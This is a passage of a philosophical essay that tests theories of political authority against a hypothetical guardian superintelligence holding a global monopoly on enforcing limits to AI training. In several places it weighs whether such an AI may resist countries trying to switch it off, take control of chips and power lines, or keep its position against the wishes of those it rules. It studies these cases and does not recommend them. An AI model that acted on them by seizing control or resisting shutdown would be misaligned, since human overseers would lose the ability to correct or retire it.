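Spafford's examples don't answer another version of the objection. If people are naturally free and states are artificial, then a state is a stranger to everyone who never consented to it. It is hard to see why it may tax them or enforce its laws against them when a foreign government may not. Hardly anyone thinks that the United States may tax people in China. If a local government's right to rule came from knowing its residents better and doing the job more efficiently, a foreign government would be allowed to take over if its bureaucracy were efficient enough.

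The guardian AI is in the same position as that foreign government. It has no more connection with the programmer than Washington has with a shopkeeper in Shanghai, and it can run things better than anyone. If efficiency is enough to permit enforcement, the guardian may enforce almost anything anywhere. Simmons would be more consistent if he said that an illegitimate government may enforce only what anyone in its position could enforce, as in his example of the rapists. That answer protects his theory, but it would permit fewer ordinary taxes and regulations than his tolerance of decent governments suggests.

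An illegitimate ruler might also make rules that later acquire some authority of their own. *Justificatory independence* argues that laws can have authority even when the institutions that made them do not, and even when the laws don't just repeat what morality already requires. If the guardian set a standard format for reporting AI accidents, and every laboratory came to rely on it, the programmer might have a duty to her colleagues to use it, but that wouldn't give her a duty to obey the guardian's next rule.

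### Authority without obedience

So far, authority has included a right to be obeyed. Applbaum (2010), in *Legitimacy without the Duty to Obey*, denies that it has to. He treats legitimacy as a moral power, an ability to change what other people are morally entitled to. He distinguishes having a duty from being liable, which means that someone else can change one's moral position.

Suppose a legitimate government bans protests on a bridge, and a woman sits down there because she believes the ban is unjust. On this theory, the ban may entitle the police to carry her off, which they were not entitled to do before, but that does not mean she was wrong to sit down. Applbaum finds this account of civil disobedience attractive because it allows responsible citizens to break an unjust law while accepting that the government is legitimate.

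Zhu (2012), in *Legitimacy as a Mere Moral Power?*, replies that the older view can also explain the protester. A duty to obey could be real and still give way to something more important. Most people think, for example, that a promise to meet a friend for lunch creates a duty, but that someone may break the promise to take an injured stranger to the hospital.

Zhu also argues that Applbaum's theory contains more than it admits. In a boxing match, each boxer is permitted to hit the other, but neither has a duty to stand still and be hit. If the police have only a permission to remove the protester, she may hold on to the railings. Applbaum does not want that result, and says that people under a legitimate ruler have a duty not to use certain kinds of resistance. Zhu points out that this gives the ruler a claim against its subjects, on top of the bare power. (He later defended a view of legitimacy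 without political obligation himself, in *Farewell to Political Obligation*.)

*Political Legitimacy* (2024) raises another objection, arguing that nobody can work out what legitimacy implies without looking at the moral argument for the right to rule. Applbaum (2024) agrees in his reply, *Legitimacy Revisited*, that his own moral theory, on which legitimacy depends on free group agency, ordinarily does support a duty to obey. But he argues that the meaning of the word "legitimacy" should not settle in advance whether there is such a duty.

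His theory would leave defenders of a guardian AI with less to prove, because they would no longer have to show that the programmer must stop when it tells her to. But they would still need to explain where its moral power came from. Applbaum stresses that a moral power differs from a causal power that someone is justified in using. The ability to cut off her electricity is a causal power. Even if the guardian is justified in using it to prevent a disaster, that doesn't necessarily give it the ability to change her rights by issuing a rule.

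### A city where nobody can disobey

These theories all assume a ruler that makes rules people can break. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who works on the ethics of AI, asks what would happen if they couldn't. In Meta's virtual world Horizons, an invisible boundary around each avatar makes groping impossible, instead of forbidding it and punishing those who do it. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar imagines a place called Pre-Emptopolis that works like this throughout.

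Its residents spend most of their time in an online world run by a single set of programs. They can't hit each other or steal each other's virtual property, and language models block any message that breaks the designers' rules. Nobody has to threaten them, because they can only do what the designers have allowed.

Lazar argues that a duty to obey makes sense only if people could disobey, so the question of obedience does not arise in Pre-Emptopolis, where the designers decide which actions are possible. But people there could still ask what gives the designers the right to decide this. The right to govern must therefore be able to exist without a duty to obey. Lazar concludes that Simmons was wrong to pair the two, and that the right to govern pairs instead with a duty not to resist or interfere with the governing power.

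Lazar's view differs from Simmons's less than it first seems to. Simmons holds that subjects owe a legitimate state not only general obedience but also duties not to resist its lawful coercion and not to set up as its rival. Lazar keeps these two duties and drops the general duty to obey. He adds that resisting a ruler differs from resisting one of its decisions, which the right to govern doesn't rule out. So if the guardian had authority over the programmer in Lazar's sense, it would be wrong for her to try to disable it, but not necessarily wrong to try to get one harmless run past it.

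Another problem is that Lazar's argument against a duty to obey seems to apply to a duty not to resist as well. The residents of Pre-Emptopolis can presumably still log off and organize against its designers, but a guardian that controlled the physical world might make resistance as impossible as disobedience. If people can't have a duty to obey when they can't disobey, by the same reasoning they can't have a duty not to resist when they can't resist. Lazar could reply that they would have the duty if they ever became able to resist, but Simmons could say the same about obedience. The example does show that people can ask who has the right to govern even where nobody gives orders, but it is less convincing about which duty goes with that right.

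### Who authorized it?

Lazar agrees with Simmons that good results are not enough. He asks what people with power use it for, how they use it, and whether they have a right to it. Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post, often reaches reasonable verdicts by careful procedures. But it exists because Facebook decided to create it, so in Lazar's view it has no authority to govern.

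He thinks authority has to come from the people subject to it, through democratic procedures. Otherwise the ruler is their superior, and they are not shaping their shared life together. He allows an exception for grave and urgent threats, where unaccountable power may be the only way to prevent something terrible, but he says such cases should be rare.

This requirement is easier to satisfy than Simmons's demand for each person's consent. Lazar thinks that people under a democratically authorized government have implicitly authorized it, including those who could have taken part but chose not to. But a guardian AI founded by the major powers would fail even this test, because nobody in the programmer's country had a vote. Thirty years of peace would justify only what the guardian uses its power for. A fair world referendum, repeated from time to time, might satisfy Lazar, provided the guardian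 would accept losing it.

### A guardian that prevents and never commands

The guardian's founders might try to avoid this argument by building something like Pre-Emptopolis. The guardian could arrange for every advanced chip to shut down when a training run passes the limit, instead of ordering the programmer to stop. Since it would neither issue commands nor claim obedience, the question of its authority would not arise, just as it doesn't for a mountain range that an army can't cross.

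This would answer one of the anarchist's complaints. Simmons says that states claim obedience without having shown that anyone owes it to them, and this guardian doesn't claim obedience. But a guardian, unlike a mountain, is built by people. A farmer can object when someone puts a wall across his field, even if no one has ordered him to do anything. Likewise, the programmer can ask who had the right to put the limit in her chips.

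Suppose she then designs a chip without the limit and keeps the design to herself. Her run is still harmless. If the guardian's defenders say she is doing wrong merely because the guardian set the limit, they are claiming she owes it something, and they have to explain why. If they say only that it may stop her if it can, then she and the guardian are like Zhu's boxers. She would certainly lose, but she would wrong nobody by trying. The same would be true of the smaller countries if they looked for a safe way to switch the guardian off, which its defenders would probably not want to concede.

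Taxation shows the problem clearly. A guardian could bill the programmer for its inspections and order her to pay, or it could take the money from her bank account. Taking the money requires no obedience, but the guardian needs a right to it just as much. Inspection may become an even bigger problem, because a guardian has to know about an act beforehand to make it impossible. Preventing an imminent attack is the easiest to justify, but only because anyone may do that, whether by shouting an order or by jamming the weapon.

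So a guardian that only prevents things avoids the objection to commands, but the same objection applies to its control. It also gives up some advantages of commands. Lazar points out that laws have to be public to work, since people can't follow rules they have never heard of, and that anyone willing to accept the penalty can break them openly and invite others to join in. He calls these accidental virtues because they are by-products of how law works. When software makes an act impossible, nobody needs to know there is a rule, so the programmer might spend months looking for a fault in her chips. Lazar also thinks people show at least a minimal acceptance of a government when they could resist it and don't, and a guardian that made resistance impossible could never get even that.

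The founders could restore some of this. The guardian could publish its rules, tell people whenever it blocks something, and leave them free to disobey wherever the world could survive it. It probably couldn't let people break the limit on training runs, but it could easily let them refuse to pay its tax.

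## May a guardian AI do what no private person may do?

In *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013), the philosopher Michael Huemer begins his case against governments with a vigilante who demands payment from his neighbor. You live in a village where no one stops vandals. You start capturing them at gunpoint and locking them in your basement, where you feed them and plan to keep them for a few years. After a few weeks, your neighbor agrees that crime is down, and you tell him he owes you $100 for the month. If he won't pay, you say, you will have to treat him as a criminal and lock him up with the others.

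Hardly anyone would think you had a right to the money. Yet most people accept it when governments lock up criminals and punish people who refuse to pay for it. Your neighbors would not see you as much more like a government if you gave the vandals a trial. As the anarchist think tank C4SS's *Political Authority with a Good Sense of Huemer (Part 1 of 2)* points out, forcing people to sit on your jury would only add to the coercion.

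Huemer concludes that people judge the two cases differently because of who is acting. They think a government has authority, which he defines as a moral property that lets it coerce people in ways nobody else may and obliges people to obey it when they would not have to obey anyone else. He rejects contracts, democracy, good consequences and fairness as sources of this property. In his view, a government may use force only where a private person may.

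Huemer later explains in *Michael Huemer Responds to Critics, Part 2* that he means private agents of every kind, including Exxon and the Catholic Church. The comparison creates only a presumption, but someone who thinks a government may do more than Exxon has to name a difference between them that would explain why.

Suppose a company switched on the guardian AI that the treaty describes, with the same mandate and safeguards, without asking any government. Many people would call this a coup. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2013), Huemer asks whether people would trust an enormous corporation with a monopoly and armed collectors if every adult received one voting share, and suggests they would not. The treaty's defenders would have to explain what the governments' signatures add, which is difficult in the programmer's case because her government never signed.

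### How much authority would a guardian need?

Huemer thinks the usual idea of a state's authority has five features: generality, particularity, content-independence, comprehensiveness and supremacy. The guardian's defenders could defend its authority without claiming all five.

Generality means that the state may impose its rules on nearly everyone under it, and that nearly everyone has a duty to obey. The guardian needs generality more than any state does, because a country can survive a few thousand people who ignore its laws, but a ban on rival superintelligences could fail if just one person ignored it.

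Particularity means that authority applies to a specific population. People in Lyon owe France an obedience that they don't owe Peru. A guardian that covers the whole Earth has no foreigners, so its defenders don't have to explain why its authority stops at a border. But they also can't use citizenship or territory to explain why it has authority over anyone.

Content-independence would bind the driver on the empty road to the speed limit, and Huemer considers it essential to authority. In his terms, someone who thinks a state may enforce only the objectively correct laws doesn't believe in its authority. A guardian would therefore not need this kind of authority to stop dangerous training runs, but it would need it to stop the programmer's harmless one.

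Comprehensiveness means the state may regulate many areas of life, such as wages, medicines and schools. A guardian AI with a narrow mandate would lack most of this authority, although enforcing the mandate could restore some of it. Forethought's nightwatchmen, for example, would have to monitor heavy industry.

Finally, supremacy means that nobody ranks above the state or has an equal right to give orders within its territory. A guardian would need more supremacy than any government claims, because governments recognize each other as equals.

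Huemer's case against authority would still apply to a guardian that gave up comprehensiveness, because he allows that authority can be limited in scope, depend on conditions and give way to strong opposing reasons. But a narrower claim would avoid his argument that the state has no real authority because it is entitled to do so little of what it does. Huemer sorts what states do into nine kinds of law and policy. He accepts laws that protect people's rights, policies that provide public goods, and possibly laws that secure the state's own monopoly. He rejects the rest, including paternalistic laws and favors for special interests.

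The philosopher Bas van der Vossen replies in *On Legitimacy* that this doesn't follow. A right to rule may be a right to enforce only some laws, and a state that protects people's rights very well might keep that right despite passing unjust laws of other kinds. Whoever is right about states, most of the guardian's work would be of kinds Huemer accepts. The main exception is its monopoly, which Huemer is unsure about.

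A guardian that claims less authority can also be harder to defend. In a 2021 book, Huemer debated the philosopher Daniel Layman, who thinks that states differ from vigilantes because only states can secure everyone's equal liberty. According to Horn's *Michael Huemer and Daniel Layman, Is Political Authority An Illusion?*, Layman grants authority to governments that define, judge and enforce rights comprehensively, through institutions that everyone can equally hold to account. A guardian with a narrow mandate would leave most rights for others to define, and the programmer could not hold it to account, so its defenders cannot simply use Layman's argument to distinguish it from a vigilante.

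### Would a neighbor be allowed to do it?

Huemer's comparison gives different results for the guardian's five powers.

On Huemer's view, as on Simmons's, a guardian AI may clearly stop an imminent attack, since anyone may knock a weapon out of an attacker's hand. Huemer also accepts laws that protect individual rights.

Inspection is harder to justify. A neighbor may notice from the street that a house is unusually hot, and may break in if he smells gas. But he may not search every house in town in case somebody has left the gas on. By the same standard, the guardian could measure the heat from data centers by satellite, and enter one if it had specific grounds for alarm. Routine searches of people nobody suspects would need their agreement, just as a homeowner agrees to let an insurer check the wiring.

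Whether the ban on rivals is justified depends on how dangerous the banned activity is. A neighbor may stop someone from building a bomb in his garage, and may take the car keys from a drunk who would probably have got home safely. So the programmer can't defend her run just by saying it will probably turn out fine. If one run in ten of that size caused a catastrophe, anyone could justifiably cut her power. But if the only objection is that her run exceeds a cautious limit set by a committee, a neighbor who cut her power would be committing vandalism. On Huemer's view, the same holds for the guardian.

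A vigilante may refuse to hand over his gun to a gang that wants to rob the village. Likewise, the guardian could resist a country that wanted to switch it off in order to invade a neighbor. But if peaceful villagers tell the vigilante to disband his patrol because they don't like being watched, he may not fight them to keep it going. The smaller countries that want to retire the guardian might be in the villagers' position. Huemer also argues that a state's good results cannot explain why others may not do what the state does, or why they may not use force against it. If the guardian may shut down a dangerous AI system, so may anyone else who can do it as safely.

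The guardian's tax looks like the vigilante's demand for $100. But Huemer thinks taxes are justified if, and only if, voluntary ways of funding a government prove unworkable. A superintelligence would have less justification for taxing people than most governments do, because it could probably earn the money it needs, as Neyman hopes his watchman will.

### Why people might believe in authority anyway

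Most people think that at least some governments have authority, and Huemer believes most political philosophers agree. He admits this is some evidence against his view. In *The Psychology of Authority*, he argues that people would probably believe in the authority of powerful governments whether or not it existed, so their belief is little evidence that it exists.

His main evidence is Stanley Milgram's research on obedience. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes the study Milgram published in 1963, for which he tested 40 men aged 20 to 50 at Yale University. Each volunteer was told he was helping with a study of learning, and took the role of "teacher". An actor played the "learner", and an experimenter gave the instructions. Whenever the learner made a mistake, the teacher had to give him an electric shock 15 volts stronger than the last, up to 450 volts. The shocks were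 fake, but the teacher had felt a real one of 45 volts. As the voltage rose, the learner protested and eventually stopped responding, but the experimenter told the teacher to carry on. Most people who hear about the setup expect the teacher to refuse. According to the British Psychological Society, 26 of the 40 men in one version continued to the highest level.

Huemer adds several other biases. People who obey out of fear may prefer to think they obey out of duty. People also tend to believe what others believe and to assume their own society's ways are right. Uniforms, oaths and courtrooms with raised benches strengthen the impression of authority. Hostages sometimes bond with their captors, and Huemer suspects citizens have a milder version of the same response to governments they can't escape.

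Milgram's result of 26 out of 40 makes people look more obedient than his research as a whole does. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 versions of the experiment with 740 participants and found that 43.6 percent continued to the maximum shock. The rate depended partly on how close the teacher was to the learner, whether other people urged him to disobey, and how legitimate the experimenter seemed. The effect of legitimacy suggests that people were also judging whether the experimenter was entitled to give orders, which fits poorly with the idea of an instinct to obey whoever has power.

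Later researchers have usually stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons. In Grzyb and Dolinski's Polish experiment, 36 of 40 people in the standard role pressed all ten switches. This 90 percent can't be compared directly with Milgram's figures, since some of those who reached 150 volts might have refused at 200. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) also tested whether people would obey less if they first had to teach the learner the material, and the results partly supported this.

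Critics have also questioned whether Milgram's volunteers believed the shocks were real. Caspar (2021), in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, avoided this problem by having pairs of volunteers take turns giving each other real, mildly painful shocks on the experimenter's orders. Critics also suggest that Milgram's volunteers may have been cooperating with a scientific project they believed in. Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, restaged five versions of the experiment with 14 professional actors, who developed characters and did not know everything that would happen, and interviewed them about how far they had identified with the experimenter and with the learner. If people continue giving shocks because they share the experimenter's aims, the results are weaker evidence of blind obedience.

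### Orders from a robot

*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) describes an experiment by psychologists at SWPS University in Poland. A humanoid robot told people to press ten buttons for shocks of up to 150 volts, while a control group took the same orders from a human. According to Science in Poland, the team screened volunteers for knowledge of Milgram's work. About 90 percent of people in both groups obeyed to the end.

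The gap was wider when the work was merely dull. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025), people did a tedious computer task under a robot or a human supervisor. Obedience to the robot was substantial, at 63 percent, compared with 75 percent for the human.

Neither experiment involved a machine with power over anyone. The participants had volunteered for a study and could reasonably assume that scientists had chosen the robot's orders and would step in if something went wrong. They may have been obeying the scientists through the robot. People might at first treat a guardian AI the same way, as a spokesman for the governments that built it. Even so, the results make it doubtful that people would refuse a guardian AI's orders just because they came from a machine.

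### What can obedience prove?

If people are inclined to see authority wherever there is power, their belief that a government has authority is weak evidence that it does, but some governments could still have it. Huemer uses this inclination to answer an appeal to popular opinion. To show that authority doesn't exist, he still needs his arguments against the theories that try to explain it.

Obeying is also different from believing in a duty to obey. Milgram's volunteers often objected aloud while they carried on, and some may have thought they were doing wrong. Horn doubts that most people see government orders as morally binding. He thinks that when a tax bill arrives, they care about whether it follows the proper procedure and what will happen if they don't pay. If he is right, Huemer has much less belief in authority to explain away.

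Huemer's method relies on people's judgments about vigilantes, which could be affected by some of the same biases as their judgments about the state. People are more used to police officers than to private citizens who imprison others, and governments have reason to encourage disapproval of vigilantes. Huemer would need to explain why familiarity distorts people's judgments about the state but not their judgments about vigilantes.

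People's biases about a guardian AI might reverse after it was built. Today, attachment to familiar institutions would make people suspicious of any machine that claimed a right to rule, so their discomfort is not very strong evidence against it. After thirty years the guardian would be the familiar institution, and the same attachment could bias people in its favor. Huemer says captives are most likely to bond with a captor who is dangerous, can't be escaped or overpowered, shows some mercy and keeps them isolated. A kind guardian that covered the whole Earth would come close to meeting these conditions, since nobody would live outside its rule.

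### Owners and rulers

If popular belief counts for little, the argument depends largely on whether the comparison with private people is fair. Kevin Vallier opened a 2013 symposium on Huemer's book, held on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, by arguing that Huemer "proves too much", because property rights have the same problem as governments. An owner decides how a piece of land is used, everyone else has to comply, and the owner may use force against people who don't.

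In *Michael Huemer Responds to Critics, Part 1*, Huemer answers that owning a car doesn't place him above anyone, because other people have the same rights over their own cars. A state, by contrast, claims rights that it denies to everyone else. He adds that the absence of property rights would not give authority to any government.

*Property and Authority* (Vallier, 2013) responds that unequal authority worries people only because authority itself does. Anyone who uses force to impose a view of how people should live together has to justify it, whether or not others could do the same. People disagree deeply about property, and a society without a state would still enforce one side's view of it. A reader of *An Introduction to the Problem of Authority* (Huemer, 2025) made a similar objection, asking by what authority ownership exists.

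Huemer's answer works fairly well for cars, and it makes the guardian look worse, since nobody else is allowed to hold the guardian's position. But Vallier's worry becomes serious if someone could gain the guardian's powers by buying property. Suppose a company bought every factory that makes advanced chips and leased the chips only to customers who accepted a limit on training runs. The company would have stopped the programmer without claiming any authority over her. Huemer could say that she remains free to build her own factory, whereas a guardian might forbid it. That is a difference in principle, but it would not help her much, because an advanced chip factory costs billions of dollars.

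The objection also affects the programmer's complaint that the guardian interfered with her computers, which assumes that she had a right to exclude it from them. Most people would grant her that right, but few think that ownership entitles someone to put everyone else in serious danger. So the guardian needs to justify the interference, but her ownership doesn't settle whether it can.

### Giants

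Van der Vossen doubts that rules for neighbors always apply to governments. In *On the Method of Huemer’s The Problem of Political Authority* (2013), he imagines giants, who are like people but much bigger, stronger and harder to hurt. A neighbor may step into a mild domestic quarrel, but perhaps a giant should not, because he might kill the whole family if he lost his temper. If giants were also calmer and less biased than people, though, it might make sense to ask them to settle disputes and do our justified coercing for us. If states are like these giants, we can't infer what a state may do from what a neighbor may do.

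Huemer treats this as an attempt to identify the difference his method requires, but he does not think it is enough. Some humans are also unusually good at settling disputes, he argues, and anyone content with them should be free to avoid the giants. Even if every human method were terrible, he does not see how giants could create duties just by telling people to do things, or how they could be entitled to force people to obey when a human would not be. States also differ from giants because ordinary people run them.

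That last point does not apply to a guardian AI, which would be about as close to a calm giant as anyone could build. The point about human alternatives may also fail if human inspectors couldn't keep up with superintelligent systems. Huemer's remaining point is harder to answer. A giant may hold up a collapsing bridge if no one else can, but this doesn't entitle him to decide which bridges people may cross.

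The guardian's reach also gives it reason for restraint. A neighbor who wrongly cuts the power to one data center does limited damage, but a flaw in the guardian's judgment could shut down every laboratory on Earth in the same afternoon. The guardian might therefore need better evidence than a neighbor would before acting, at least when it has time to look for that evidence.

### Coercion without violence

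Huemer defines coercion as the use or threat of physical force against a person. Christopher Morris (2013), in *Michael Huemer on the State’s Political Authority*, finds this odd, because the threat of a fine can also coerce someone. Huemer replies in the book that fines are ultimately backed by force. A driver who ignores a fine may lose his license, and if he keeps driving, the police will eventually come for him. Morris doubts that every law needs force behind it. He argues that states also depend on people's acceptance, and cites the sudden collapse of the Shah's regime in Iran.

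Morris also thinks Huemer puts too much weight on coercion in explaining authority. For Hobbes and Raz, authority is mainly a power to give people reasons to act by issuing commands, and the right to coerce is secondary. If the laws were good and everyone was informed and rational, a state could have authority without coercing anyone. Morris still agrees with Huemer that real states lack the sweeping authority that the five features describe.

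Huemer answers that he has little interest in what words mean, and that he might not object to a state that never used force. He doesn't think such a state could last, because some people would break its laws and others would do the same once they saw that the lawbreakers faced no consequences.

The definition of coercion matters more for a guardian than Huemer's answer suggests, because a guardian that only disabled chips might not count as coercing anyone. The comparison with private people still works even if the definition doesn't cover this case. A neighbor who cut the programmer's power line at night would wrong her without touching her.

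### The longer route

Huemer often assumes that people can work out their duties and carry them out individually. Massimo Renzo (2013), in *Natural Duties and Political Authority*, objects that some duties require coordination. He imagines people in a boat who can't swim and have to row to land. If each of them rows as hard as possible in his own way, they will get nowhere. They need a common technique, direction and system for taking rests. Reasonable people can disagree about all of these, so somebody, say Bob, has to decide.

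In Renzo's view, Bob's authority extends only as far as his task. He can't order the others to dance for him or to pay $50 to a friend who helped him get the job. But if he chooses a route that turns out to be longer than necessary, they still have to row it. Renzo thinks states deserve the same leeway, as long as their rules are not too unreasonable, because no authority is infallible.

This suits a guardian with a narrow mandate better than it suits most states. Nobody can calculate exactly how large a training run must be to be dangerous, but developers need to know where the limit is. Any limit will probably let through some dangerous runs or stop some harmless ones. The programmer's lost run might then be like the extra stretch of rowing.

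Huemer has two replies. The first is that people often coordinate without a ruler. Typists all over the world use much the same keyboard layout, though no law requires it, and people share languages without anyone punishing those who invent words. But a limit on training runs is much less likely to hold without enforcement. A keyboard maker who changes the layout mostly hurts his own sales, while a developer who breaks a limit that everyone else respects could gain an enormous advantage.

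Huemer also replies that needing an authority doesn't make its mistakes permissible. Suppose a farmer is the only person who knows how to grow food. If he steals a lollipop from a little girl, he can still grow food, and everyone still needs him, but he shouldn't have stolen it. Huemer says the same about a state that enforces a bad law.

He is right that being necessary doesn't excuse everything. But leaving a safety margin is part of preventing catastrophes in a way that stealing lollipops is not part of farming. A closer comparison is a farmer who sprays slightly beyond his own field because he can't see exactly where it ends. The farmer may have acted reasonably, but he should still pay for his neighbor's spoiled crops.

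How much leeway the guardian deserves therefore depends on what it could have found out. If testing individual models is impossible, a cautious limit may be the best that anyone can do, and the programmer would have a reason to respect it even though her own run is harmless. If the guardian could test her model in an afternoon but doesn't, it deserves less leeway, as Bob would if he had a map and refused to look at it.

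## Does the need to prevent catastrophe give a guardian AI authority?

Everyone may need Huemer's farmer, but that doesn't entitle him to steal a lollipop, though it might entitle him to something he needs for his work, such as water for his crops. The necessity account of authority starts from a similar thought and argues that somebody has to keep people safe, that nobody can do it without ruling, and that whoever does it therefore has a right to rule. Keeping people safe would be a guardian AI's only task, and its defenders think no task could be more necessary.

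David Hume, Elizabeth Anscombe and Christopher Heath Wellman each give a version of the argument. All three wrote about governments, so applying their arguments to a guardian AI requires some extrapolation.

### Obedience as an invention

Hume thought that a small, poor society could manage without a government, but that no society could last without rules about property and promises. Larger and richer societies need someone to enforce those rules, because people give up important distant interests for trivial temptations close at hand. He considered this weakness incurable and concluded that people must appoint magistrates and obey them. He called obedience a new duty "invented to support that of Justice".

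Hume thought a promise to obey would add nothing. *Notes on Hume's Treatise* explains that, in his view, keeping promises makes people trust each other and obeying magistrates keeps order. People need both trust and order, so neither duty has to rest on the other. He would therefore not have worried much about the programmer's lack of consent.

AI companies and governments seem to have the weakness Hume describes. They may all agree that a slower race would be safer and still be unable to resist training the next model. But in *Of Political Society*, Hume argues that countries need shared rules much less than individuals do, because they can survive without dealing with each other, and to some extent even through a general war. He concludes that the rules between countries bind less strictly. The guardian's defenders could reply that the wars Hume knew left most people alive, and an engineered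 plague might not. Hume thought the duty to follow rules grows with their usefulness, so he could accept this reply if the danger is as great as the defenders say.

### The task and the bandits

Anscombe, a British philosopher, asked in her 1978 essay "On the Source of the Authority of the State" what distinguishes a government from a gang of bandits. Greater safety alone can't be the difference. Christmas's *Rights, Uncertainty, and State Capacity* quotes her remark that if the Mafia ran a place smoothly, she might feel as safe there as people do under many governments.

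Anscombe argues that if a task is necessary in human life, whoever has that task has a right to what it requires. Wilkinson (2025) explains in *Anscombe's Philosophy of Law* that a thing is necessary in this sense if people would miss some good or suffer some evil without it. For example, bringing up children is necessary, and parents can't do it unless their children do roughly as they say, so parents have a right to obedience. The state's task is to protect people from violence.

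According to the Mises Institute's *Did Anscombe Justify the State?*, Anscombe denied that private people could do all of this task themselves. Anyone may fight off an attacker, but nobody may punish him later on their own judgment. If people did, those who disagreed would attack them, and soon everyone would be fighting. Governments differ from bandits because they have a system for administering justice. The article objects that people without a government could set up private courts with fair procedures, a possibility Anscombe doesn't consider.

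Anscombe's argument supports a guardian AI's authority less than its defenders might hope. Neyman's watchman would destroy an invader's weapons, which Anscombe thinks anyone may do, but it would hold no trials. If it permanently closed a laboratory because it believed the staff had planned an attack, it would act on its own opinion, like someone who takes private revenge. Even if its opinion were far more accurate, it would probably have to show its evidence to a court and let the staff answer before it could claim the authority that Anscombe gives to governments.

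How the guardian came to power would matter less to her than to Simmons. Wilkinson reports that she thought a crime syndicate could become a real authority if its legal system came to protect people, and that a government could turn into bandits. So a guardian that took power in a coup might gain authority by doing its job properly.

### Borrowing Cathy's car

In *Samaritanism and the Duty to Obey the Law*, Wellman develops an argument he first made in 1996. He begins with a bumper sticker he saw as a child, which compared taxation to slavery. He thinks the comparison is surprisingly hard to answer, because governments do coerce people without their consent. Pointing out that people benefit from the coercion doesn't answer it, since an investment company may not take control of someone's savings merely because it would manage them well.

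Wellman justifies coercing each person by appealing to other people's needs. In *Doing One's Fair Share* (Wellman and Simmons, 2005), he imagines that Amy will die unless she gets to a hospital, and that Beth can take her there in time only by commandeering Cathy's car. He thinks Beth is permitted to take the car, and that a state is likewise permitted to coerce each person if that is the only way to rescue everyone else from life without a government.

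The argument depends on the claims that states provide vital benefits, that people could not get these benefits without a state, and that states can provide them without imposing unreasonable burdens. If an ambulance is waiting outside, Beth may not take the car. Even if there is no ambulance, she may not run Cathy over to save time.

Wellman argues that without a government, even well-meaning people would disagree about who owns what. A few thieves would get away with stealing, so other people would spend more time guarding their things and less time making them. Victims who punished offenders themselves would sometimes punish the wrong person or go too far, and offenders' families would retaliate.

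In the guardian's case, the programmer is in Cathy's position, and her computers play the role of the car. The guardian wouldn't have to convince the programmer that its peace is good for her, because it would be stopping her run for the sake of strangers. But Wellman admits that this part of his argument shows only that coercion is permissible. A philosophical anarchist could accept this and still deny that anyone has a duty to obey. Wellman hopes to derive that duty from the same emergency, since Cathy arguably ought to lend her car if Amy's life depends on it. But most states would survive any one person's disobedience, so he also appeals to fairness, arguing that each person should do a share of the rescue.

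### The lifeboat

Huemer rejects political authority but accepts a case much like Beth's. A lifeboat is taking on water, the passengers won't bail, and one of them has a gun. A review of his book at Econlib quotes his view that the armed passenger may force the others to bail, provided he has good reason to think his plan will do far more good than harm. The armed passenger may not make them scoop water into the boat or pray to Poseidon. A state may likewise take what it needs to prevent a disaster, but not "a little extra to buy itself something nice".

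Having a gun and a good plan doesn't make this passenger the captain. He may order people to bail because bailing will save them, so his right to give the order depends on its content, whereas authority is supposed to be content-independent.

Simmons has a similar objection to all necessity accounts. Even if a state's tasks are necessary, they often don't require everyone to comply every time. If thirty-nine of a boat's forty passengers are bailing, it may float just as well without the last one's help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* points out that legal systems work well despite some harmless disobedience, contrary to Hume's view that society could not exist without "exact obedience" to magistrates.

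Anscombe could answer that only the system as a whole has to be necessary. As Wilkinson reads her, a law gets its force from the legal system it belongs to, as a rule of chess gets its force from the game. An unnecessary or unjust law can therefore bind people as long as the system still protects them. Similarly, parents may send a child to bed at eight without proving that staying up until nine would be harmful.

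But under Anscombe's principle, a ruler has only the authority its task requires. A guardian's task requires everyone to respect the limit on training runs only if the guardian can't allow harmless runs without also allowing dangerous ones.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further problem about where to draw lines. A country needs some age of consent and some acceptable level of risk, but several would do, so no particular one is necessary. Thomas Aquinas called such choices "determinations". The limit on training runs is one of them, and the need for a limit doesn't explain why the programmer has to respect this one instead of a slightly higher one that would be just as safe. Drivers have to keep to a particular side of the road because everyone else does, but a harmless training run stays harmless whatever limit other developers observe.

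Wellman could give a better answer. He thinks victims are bad judges of their own cases because they want revenge. Developers are probably also bad judges of their own models, because they want to train them. If each developer could ignore the limit whenever she thought her training run was harmless, the most overconfident ones would go ahead. The comparison with the idle passenger also fails here, because the world might not survive one hostile superintelligence, whereas a state can survive one tax evader. So this limit, unlike nearly all laws, may need everyone's compliance.

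This is a good argument for an impartial judge, but it isn't clear that the guardian would be one. The programmer's model might become a rival to the guardian, so the guardian would be judging its own case when it ruled on her run. If someone impartial examined the model and found it safe, stopping the run would no longer help rescue anyone.

### How vulnerable is the world?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that at some level of technology, civilization may be almost certain to be devastated unless it gets much better at policing individuals and solving problems between countries. He calls this the vulnerable world hypothesis. For example, if anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen, somebody eventually would. Bostrom argues that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim to know that it is true.

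Some advocates of a guardian AI go further and argue that people can't learn to handle such dangers by trial and error, because they might not survive the first mistake. These advocates think no human police force could foresee every threat and watch the whole world, but a superintelligence could. They also think it would probably arrive before the other dangerous technologies.

Many experts and governments take the danger from AI itself seriously. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to one question was a 10 percent chance that people lose control of advanced AI, resulting in extinction or something comparably bad. In 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning that AI could cause catastrophic harm. But the necessity account also needs evidence that a guardian is the only adequate remedy. A guardian would be a superintelligence,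 so building one would create part of the danger.

Readers of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* disagreed about the remedy. One doubted that anyone could reliably align a superintelligence and wondered whether doing so might be at least as hard as keeping teenagers from drinking. Another thought a global monopoly on violence came alarmingly close to global authoritarianism and preferred to speed up defensive technologies. A third argued that once people know how to make self-replicating weapons cheaply, governments will have to work together to detect them.

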